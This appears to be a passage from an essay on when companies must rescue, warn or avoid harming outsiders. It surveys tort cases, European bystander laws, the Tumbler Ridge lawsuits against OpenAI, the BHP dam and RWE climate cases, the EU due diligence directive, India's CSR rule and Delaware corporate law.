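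A court decides whether someone has made matters worse by comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had never begun the activity. In a 1941 case, a public body took 178 days to repair a sea wall that it could have repaired in 14. The owners of the flooded land got no compensation, because their land would have stayed under water without the repairs. By contrast, a fire brigade that turned off a building's sprinklers had to pay when the building burned down.

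Looking at the whole activity also helps to classify harm done by inaction. A driver who forgets the handbrake has in one sense only failed to act, but the car would not have rolled down the hill if he had never driven it there. The same goes for a night shift that leaves a valve open, and for the manager whose plant pollutes the river while she answers letters. Bennett's test seemed to count her part in the damage as negative, but the court's test does not, because without the plant there would be no discharge.

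Judges have also considered barriers. In the sprinkler case, they imagined a repair crew carelessly knocking down a temporary wall that a landowner had put up against a flood. The crew would have to pay for the extra flooding. But a highway authority that had once painted "slow" on a road did not have to repaint it after it disappeared, since the road had only gone back to how it was before. McMahan's account gives similar answers because it depends on who provided the protection and whether the protection needs more from that person. Judges and a philosopher drew much the same line through different reasoning, which is some evidence that the line is not arbitrary.

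South African judges have been stricter about withdrawing help. Bilchitz notes that the country's Constitutional Court at first also relied on the distinction between negative and positive duties when it considered private bodies. In the 2011 case he cites, a trust wanted to evict a state school from its land. The court held that the trust had no duty to provide education but did have a duty not to impair the education the pupils were already getting. It allowed the eviction only after the government had found the pupils places elsewhere. A similar rule for companies would let the supermarket chain leave Bangladesh, but not immediately.

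### The exceptions

The rule against liability for failing to help has exceptions, which the UK Supreme Court took from a list by the legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. Even if the works did not create a danger, it may have to protect people from it in four situations:

- It has *assumed responsibility*, for example by promising the town that it will test the wells.
- It has *stopped someone else* from protecting them.
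- It has *special control* over the source of the danger, which may be a person. Prison officers, for instance, may be liable for damage done by young offenders in their custody.
- Its *status* creates a duty, as a parent's does towards a child.

Tindall's widow relied partly on the second exception. She argued that the arrival of the police had left the road more dangerous, because Kendall would otherwise have gone on warning drivers. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court accepted for the first time that a person can be liable for an intervention that stops someone else's rescue attempt if he should have foreseen that it might. A summary published with the judgment calls this an important development. The widow still lost, because the police had seen Kendall only as a victim and had no reason to know that he was warning anyone.

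Suppose the managers of the works tell the army that their tankers are on the way, the army turns back, and the managers send nothing. They could not defend themselves by saying that they had no duty to help. This is close to what Hanser called preventing people from being saved. But the principle is unlikely to help patients whose supplier has lost a patent case, because patent law gives the company a right to stop the supplier.

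American courts once held that a firm had no duty to rescue even its own customers. *What Would Have Seinfeld Done Had He Lived in a Jewish State?*, a 2001 law review note, recounts a 1928 Massachusetts case in which a business rented a canoe to a man it knew to be very drunk. The canoe overturned, and he clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help. The owner heard him and did nothing, and the man drowned. The court held that the owner had no duty to rescue him or to refuse him the canoe. Courts have since made exceptions for special relationships, and a business today would usually have to help a customer in danger on its premises. Third parties by definition lack such a relationship with the firm, so they have gained less from these exceptions.

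### Countries that punish bystanders

Many European countries make it a crime not to help someone in grave danger. Melkevik lists France, Norway, Germany, Poland, Russia and Italy. In France the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Companies as well as people can be guilty of crimes there. Four American states also had a general duty to aid in 2001, but the maximum penalty in Vermont was a fine of $100.

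These laws apply only when someone is in serious danger and a bystander can help safely. They would not make Roche supply cancer drugs to everyone who needs them, but they might apply to managers who ignored a call for water from people with nothing else to drink. They also treat failing to help as less serious than harming. In France, a murderer faces up to thirty years in prison, and a bystander who fails to help faces up to five. So France and England both distinguish between killing and letting die, but they differ on whether the state should enforce easy rescues.

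Melkevik thinks people obviously should save drowning children, but he opposes laws that require it. He argues that such laws are inefficient, that Europeans normally do not enforce them, and that altruism has to be a matter of private conscience. His argument about conscience has little force when only one company can help, since the townspeople need water whatever the company's motive for sending it. Enforcement is also easier in that case. Prosecutors may struggle to say which of 38 neighbours should have phoned the police, but if only one company had water to send, and its board recorded a decision to keep it, they know which company to charge and what its board knew.

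### A warning that nobody sent

A group of lawsuits now before a federal court in California depends on whether a company must warn outsiders about a danger it has discovered. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. The company closed her account without telling the police, and she opened another.

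Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, they claim that two employees who reviewed the user's account thought the user was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for doing so.

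The victims were strangers to OpenAI, so their lawyers need an exception to the rule. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California decision that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the one in this case. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games.

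The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of contributing to the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the first claim described the chatbot as the attacker's collaborator, and Newsday reports that one suit alleges aiding and abetting. If a court accepts that the chatbot's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly, the rule about rescue will be irrelevant, because OpenAI would have helped to create the danger. The chat logs are therefore important evidence. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered the company to make most of them public. The suits continue, and whether OpenAI had a duty to warn is still undecided.

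OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police. He can apologize and still consistently deny that the company had a legal duty to alert them. The moral case for a warning depends on what the reviewers knew. If they had good evidence of a plan to kill people, a phone call would have taken almost no effort, and few others could have made it. But a company that reported every alarming conversation would send the police to many harmless people, so some threshold is reasonable, and the dispute is about whether this case was above it.

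### A dam and a glacier

BHP, one of the world's largest mining companies, faces a very large claim for doing harm. In November 2015 the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil collapsed, killing 19 people and releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste, which devastated over 600 kilometres of the Doce river basin. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture between a BHP subsidiary and the Brazilian company Vale.

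In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable for the collapse of a dam in Brazil. In a later ruling, *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group UK Limited and BHP Group Limited*, the trial judge, O'Farrell (2026), restates her finding that BHP is strictly liable as a "polluter", meaning that it must pay for the damage whether or not it was careless. Under the Brazilian statute, a polluter can be anyone directly or indirectly responsible for an activity that damages the environment, so BHP was liable even though another company owned the dam. The judge also found BHP at fault. Both sides had agreed that Brazilian law applied (Linklaters, *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*), so the judgment does not change English tort law.

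The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP*. The journal puts the number of claimants at over 600,000, while *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026) gives 442,000. The claim is worth about £36 billion, according to *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026). The court has not yet held a trial on damages, and *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal* (Rose, 2026) reports a continuing dispute over which law firm should represent the victims.

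Learned Hand's test would let the managers of the works keep the weaker storage tank if a stronger one cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent. Under strict liability they may still keep it, but the works must pay for the houses below if the tank bursts. This partly solves the problem, because the residents no longer subsidise the works by bearing that loss, but compensation cannot help anyone who drowns.

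The German case *Lliuya v RWE* concerned a much smaller sum. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer, owns a house in Huaraz in Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company with no power stations in Peru, under a rule that lets owners demand protection from interference with their property. He asked RWE to pay about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of flood defences, matching its estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

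In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next thirty years at about 1%, which it considered too low. But it also held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for a share of the cost of preventing such damage, however far away the victim lives, and that a government permit for its power stations is no defence. The court allowed no further appeal, so the decision is final. Its statement of principle does not bind other courts, though lawyers in later cases are sure to cite it.

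Lliuya's house would have been in nearly the same danger if RWE had never existed. If liability depended only on whether one company's activity made a noticeable difference, no emitter would be liable, and neither would any of the twenty factories that each put a tonne of salt in the river. The court instead made liability proportional to each company's contribution. This works for payments but would not work for a duty to stop, since no single emitter can remove the danger by closing.

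### Europe's due diligence law

Lawsuits usually come after the damage, but the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look in advance for harm to human rights and the environment. They must examine their own operations, subsidiaries and business partners, and prevent, reduce or end the harm they find. The directive's rules on remedies largely follow the UN Guiding Principles, so a company need not remedy harm that only a partner caused.

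The EU amended the directive twice before it applied to any firm, postponing it in April 2025 and reducing its scope in early 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450m turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450m turnover in the EU | More than €1.5bn turnover in the EU |
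| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Civil liability | Common EU rules | National rules |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Last resort with a harmful partner | End the relationship | Suspend it |

Companies may now focus on the parts of their business where harm is most likely and most severe. National authorities can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The works, with profits of £10m, is almost certainly too small to be covered, but a larger customer might ask about its discharge.

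The directive fits the negative-duties view in that it does not require a company to help people whose problems are unrelated to its business. But pressing a supplier to stop abuses that the company neither caused nor encouraged is a form of help, as Wood's critics said of his similar proposal. European legislators have imposed this duty only on companies connected to the abuse, which is roughly the limit Wood suggested.

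### India's two per cent

India requires large companies to spend money on good causes, even if the companies have no connection with the people helped. Under section 135 of its Companies Act 2013, a company must spend at least 2% of its average net profit over the previous three years on activities from an official list. The rule applies to companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, a turnover of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to transfer the unspent amount to a public fund or a special account, or pay a penalty.

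If the works were an Indian company with steady profits of £10m, it would have to spend £0.2m, the same as the cost of the water. Safe drinking water is on the list, and the law directs companies to give preference to the areas around their operations. The filter would not count if another law already required it, so a company cannot present compliance with pollution rules as charity. But the works could spend the whole sum on schools and leave the town without safe water, so the law enforces something like a duty of beneficence without ensuring that anyone is rescued.

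The economists Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that after the law took effect, companies that had been spending less than 2% spent more, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back. This suggests that a legal minimum can become a target. Dunfee's proposed minimum for drug companies would have made such cuts harder, because it took account of a firm's own past spending.

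Hariom Manchiraju and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the law reduced the share prices of the companies it forced to spend by 4.1% on average. Companies that advertised heavily did not lose value, perhaps because they could use good works to attract customers. The fall is evidence against the claim that helping always pays for itself, since companies could have helped voluntarily if that were true. The law may still have been worthwhile, because share prices do not include the benefits to the people helped.

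### What American managers may give away

American company law allows spending to help third parties but doesn't require it. In 1953, New Jersey's highest court upheld a $1,500 gift to Princeton University from a maker of valves and fire hydrants, after some of the company's shareholders objected. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, explicitly allows companies to donate to charity and for the public welfare. In 1969, a Delaware court upheld a gift of shares worth about $528,000 after considering whether its size and purpose were reasonable, using the limit on tax deductions as a guide.

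Courts also rarely second-guess directors who say that a decision will benefit the company in the long run. The managers of an American chemical works could send the town £0.2m worth of water without much fear of a lawsuit, and could probably fit the filter even if no law required it. The law gives managers much of the discretion that Friedman thought they should not have, but they can lose it if they say openly that they do not want to run the company for its shareholders' profit. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling shareholders of the classified advertising site Craigslist, who had used that argument to defend measures against their fellow shareholder eBay.

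Managers may spend a reasonable amount of the shareholders' money on helping outsiders, but they may not illegally poison a river to increase profits. Delaware judges have held that directors breach their duty to the company if they knowingly make it break the law for profit, even when the profit is larger than the fine. The law therefore matches the ordinary distinction between harming and helping only where legislators have prohibited the harm.

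Since 2013, Delaware has also let businesses register as *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects. If the works were one of these, its directors would have to consider the thirsty town. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the townspeople could not sue if the directors ignored them.
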